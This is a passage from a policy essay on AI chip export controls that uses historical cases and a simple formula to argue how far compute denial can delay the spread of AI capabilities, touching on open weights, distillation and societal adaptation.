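The AI chip rules already show some of the same strain. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a 2022 graphics card for gamers, scores about 5,300 TPP, which is above the 4,800 threshold. Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China. In January 2026 BIS kept the threshold but made it possible to sell chips that score more than four times the threshold. Supporters of denial can refuse to raise a limit, but every year the limit covers more ordinary products and American companies lose more sales.

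#### Encryption

For most of the 1990s, American companies could freely export mass-market software only if its encryption used short keys, usually 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a determined person to try them all. In August 1995 a French researcher broke one in eight days using the idle time of about 120 workstations and two larger machines.

The government also opened a criminal investigation of the programmer Phil Zimmermann after his encryption program PGP spread abroad, but dropped it in 1996 without charges. Supporters of PGP printed its source code in books, which the rules did not cover, and volunteers overseas scanned the pages back into computers. Court rulings and executive action then rolled back the controls, as the Knight First Amendment Institute essay recounts, and in January 2000 the government freed most retail encryption from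 them.

The policy lasted roughly a decade in that form and failed to keep strong encryption from anyone who badly wanted it. It also left ordinary users less secure for far longer. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the deliberately weak keys and that attackers could trick browsers into using them.

The PGP precedent suggests that controls on model weights and algorithms would be hard to enforce, because people can copy them as easily as they copied PGP. It applies much less to chips, because an H100 is a physical product that can't be copied like software.

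#### Satellites

Two Chinese rockets carrying American-built satellites failed in 1995 and 1996, and engineers from the American manufacturers helped investigate. Members of Congress feared that the engineers' advice would improve Chinese missiles, so Congress moved commercial communications satellites from the Commerce Department's control list to the State Department's munitions list, effective March 1999. After that, even a sale to a NATO ally had to go through the licensing system for weapons.

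The change made it harder for China to sell launches to Western customers. But European manufacturers began designing satellites without controlled American parts, and in 2005 a Chinese rocket launched one of them, the French-built Apstar 6. American manufacturers lost market share, although a slump in the telecoms industry after 2000 also hurt them. In 2014, more than 15 years after the change, the government moved most commercial satellites back to the Commerce list but kept the ban on sending them to China.

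The satellite case is the best historical example for supporters of stack export. Allied companies already made good satellites, so customers who disliked the American rules could buy from them. Buyers of AI chips have no such alternative yet, so CoCom's experience with computers is the closer match. The satellite case will become more relevant if Huawei ever has enough good chips to export.

### Why a fixed ability spreads

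None of these controls had to deal with anything quite like the falling cost of AI. Training a model to sort a standard set of photographs with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023).

They distinguish two effects of this trend. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model of a given quality. The performance effect is that anyone with a fixed budget can train a better model than before. The leaders also benefit from the performance effect, so they can stay ahead while others gain the capabilities the leaders had earlier.

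Toner concludes that chip controls suit policies aimed at the frontier, meaning whatever the best models can do at the time, much better than policies aimed at a fixed ability, such as helping a novice to attack a power grid. This is because working at the frontier always takes a great many chips, while a fixed ability may need a world-class data centre at first and only a good gaming computer a couple of years later.

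A short formula shows how long denial can delay a fixed ability. Suppose that a country has only one-Rth of the computing power it needs to train a certain model. Each year, better methods divide the computing power needed by g, and the country multiplies its own supply by h. The shortfall therefore shrinks by a factor of g × h a year, and it disappears after t years, where

t = ln(R) / ln(g × h).

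If R is 14, about the ratio between the largest American data centre and Huawei's at Horinger, and g = 3 and h = 2, then after one year the model needs a third as much computing power and the country has twice as much. The shortfall drops from 14 to about 2.3. The country closes it completely after ln(14) / ln(6), or about 1.5 years in total.

Because the delay grows with the logarithm of R, much stricter denial lengthens it only slightly. Doubling R from 14 to 28 adds about 0.4 years. To hold the country back for five years at the same rates, the United States would need to leave it with about 1/7,800 of the computing power required.

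The result depends heavily on g, which nobody knows well. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the improvement from better algorithms at about threefold a year, but it measured the cost of running models rather than training them. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho's best guess for training is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range from twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest figure. It tracks the smallest training run that reaches each level of ability, which is close to what matters to a country trying to catch up. But Ho warns that estimates of this type often rest on a handful of models.

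With R still at 14, the delays in years are:

| Efficiency gain a year | Basis | If the country's supply doubles every year | If its supply does not grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Low end of Ho's range | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 3 times | *The Price of Progress* | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 10 times | Ho's best guess | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 60 times | MIRI | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Perfect enforcement, which would stop the country's supply from growing, adds about 11 months if efficiency improves threefold a year, but only about three months if it improves tenfold. The faster methods improve, the less it matters how many chips smugglers get through, at least for an ability that somebody has already achieved.

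In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) models groups that compare the value of a capability with the cost of getting it. As the cost falls, more groups find the capability worth pursuing, so officials have more groups to stop.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the target as fixed, but the leaders keep adding computing power. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Suppose the leader's computing power quadruples each year while the follower's doubles. When the follower reaches the original model after a year and a half, the leader has about 39 times as much computing power as the follower, instead of 14. The follower would then need about two years to match the leader's newest model. Denial can therefore produce a growing lead at the frontier even though it cannot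 stop any particular ability from spreading.

The formula also covers only when a country can train the model, but denying it compute still limits how many copies it can run after that. Pilz and his co-authors add that a leader with more copies, or faster ones, can use them to look for attacks and block them even when the follower's model is equally good.

Algorithmic improvements also help some developers more than others. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the measured progress came from the switch from an older design to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and that the benefit grows with the size of the training run. According to Ho's account of the experiments, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design in a very small run and 26 times as efficient in one 30 times larger. A student with one graphics card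 therefore gains less from these advances than the averages suggest. China is at much less of a disadvantage, because its largest runs are big enough to get most of the benefit.

Copying helps the follower. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Ho (2026) estimates that a developer who trains on a stronger model's answers may need several times less computing power to reach similar abilities. If copying cuts the computing power needed by a factor of five, a 14-fold shortfall becomes 2.8-fold, and the delay at the earlier rates falls from 18 months to seven. Ho doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold shortage across a broad range of abilities, and he thinks the leading companies could reduce copying by keeping their best models to themselves. That would protect the lead but limit sales of American models abroad.

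The formula also counts only the final training run. Ho reports that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs. A country with just enough for the final run may have to guess at the right recipe, so its delay would be longer than the formula's estimate.

### Open weights and new ways of training

All of this assumes that a country or group has to train its own model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with the chips to run it can use it without delay. Pilz and his co-authors call this irreversible proliferation. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between frontier and publicly available models at a few months at most. Chip controls cannot directly lengthen that gap once a capable developer has decided to publish.

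Running a large open model still takes expensive hardware, but developers can pass many of its abilities to smaller ones. Ho gives results for DeepSeek's R1 and for smaller models that learned from its answers:

| Model | Mathematics test | Graduate-level science test |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Small model with 32 billion weights | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Small model with 1.5 billion weights | 83.9% | 33.8% |

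At half a byte per weight, the larger of the two small models needs 16 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming card. The smallest needs less than one gigabyte and can run on a phone. It kept most of R1's skill at mathematics, but its science score was little better than the 25 percent expected from guessing. Models retain narrow skills much better than broad knowledge through this process. *Small models, big threats* (2026) studies the harm that people could do with models of fewer than 30 billion weights, and concludes that their modest computing needs complicate safety rules designed for very large models. Export controls on data-centre chips have almost no effect on such uses.

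Changes in training have also weakened controls. Until about 2024, developers improved their models mainly through larger pretraining runs, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Regulators could therefore identify dangerous models by the size of the run. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points out that companies now also improve results by training a model further after pretraining or by giving it more time to reason about each question.

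A threshold on training compute, such as the Diffusion Rule's 10^26 operations, can miss a very good model. OpenAI's GPT-5 took less computing power to train than the older GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, because the company put more effort into the later stages of training a smaller model. Epoch AI did not expect GPT-6 to repeat this. A model also becomes more capable when it reasons for longer, which requires no new training run, so an inspector who monitored only training would miss the improvement.

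These changes weaken limits on training more than controls on chips, because reinforcement learning and long reasoning both use chips heavily. But they do affect which chips matter, because a developer can spread reinforcement learning over several data centres more easily than pretraining, since the model's attempts at a problem can run separately. Ten unrelated rentals of 700 H100s each, all below the threshold in BIS's remote-access rule, would therefore be more useful to a Chinese company now than in 2023.

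Governments might try to restrict the research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how they could verify an international halt to dangerous AI. It cites an analysis that found developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to work out about half of the methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. No known method could find every cluster that small. But some ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so the most ambitious researchers would still need more chips, which would make them easier to detect.

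Scher proposes a worldwide halt, a much more ambitious goal than keeping chips from China, and lists 28 measures that might help, including whistleblower rewards, resident auditors, software that monitors employees, and lie detectors. His proposal shows how far a government might have to go to keep a fixed level of capability permanently scarce. Kapoor and Narayanan expect a serious nonproliferation regime to lead to licences for models and restrictions on publishing them, and they ask its supporters to say where they would stop.

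### Using the delay

Supporters of denial can accept nearly all of this and still argue that delay is worthwhile. Toner agrees, although she rejects permanent nonproliferation as a response to terrorists and criminals. She calls the time between a dangerous ability's first appearance and its general availability an "adaptation buffer". During that time, people know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

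*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly argues that adaptation is a necessary complement to limits on what AI systems can do. Cybersecurity offers some encouragement. Kapoor and Narayanan note that for years free tools have found software flaws far faster than any human. Attackers could use these tools too, but defenders gained more because they could examine their own systems from the inside. Security was worse in the early years of the internet, when teenagers could knock major websites offline.

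A delay helps only if developers test their models early for dangerous abilities and tell the government what they find, so that people can prepare. Defenders must also get access to the best models before attackers have anything comparable. Anthropic's Project Glasswing does this for software flaws, but Kapoor and Narayanan warn that such schemes are not enough for schools, hospitals and small public agencies. These organizations often lack the staff to install a fix even when they are given one.

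Some of the most useful defences don't involve AI. Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, watching for new diseases, and planning how to recover from a large cyberattack. These measures would also help against natural epidemics or ordinary criminals, so the money would not be wasted if the forecasts about AI were wrong.

These measures take time, though. At the rates in the worked example, officials would have a year and a half. A hospital might replace its most exposed computers in that time, but a country could hardly rebuild its electricity network. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, officials would have less than 11 months. Kapoor and Narayanan add that Washington has been slow to fund resilience because doing so requires Congress and many agencies to work together, whereas the president can act alone to restrict a company's sales.

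Better defences may also fail to keep up in some fields. Pilz and his co-authors point out that a very good protein model might not yield a cure for a poison designed with a weaker one. For such abilities, they want governments to prepare ways to restrict their spread before it begins. Toner also doubts that adaptation would be enough if several new dangers arrived within a few years.

Chip controls on China can plainly provide some of this time to prepare for threats from the Chinese government, because they delay both its models and its ability to run them widely. Their effect on criminals and terrorists is indirect, since these groups mostly use what others have built. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so slowing their training should also delay the release of new abilities that anyone can download. But a shortage of chips is also one reason these companies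 publish their weights, which partly offsets that delay.

Defenders in other countries also need time to prepare. A bank in Madrid and a hospital in Toronto run much of the same software as American ones, so an attacker who gets into one can often use the same method on the next. If Washington keeps its best models from allies while it prepares, it delays access for many defenders as well as for attackers.
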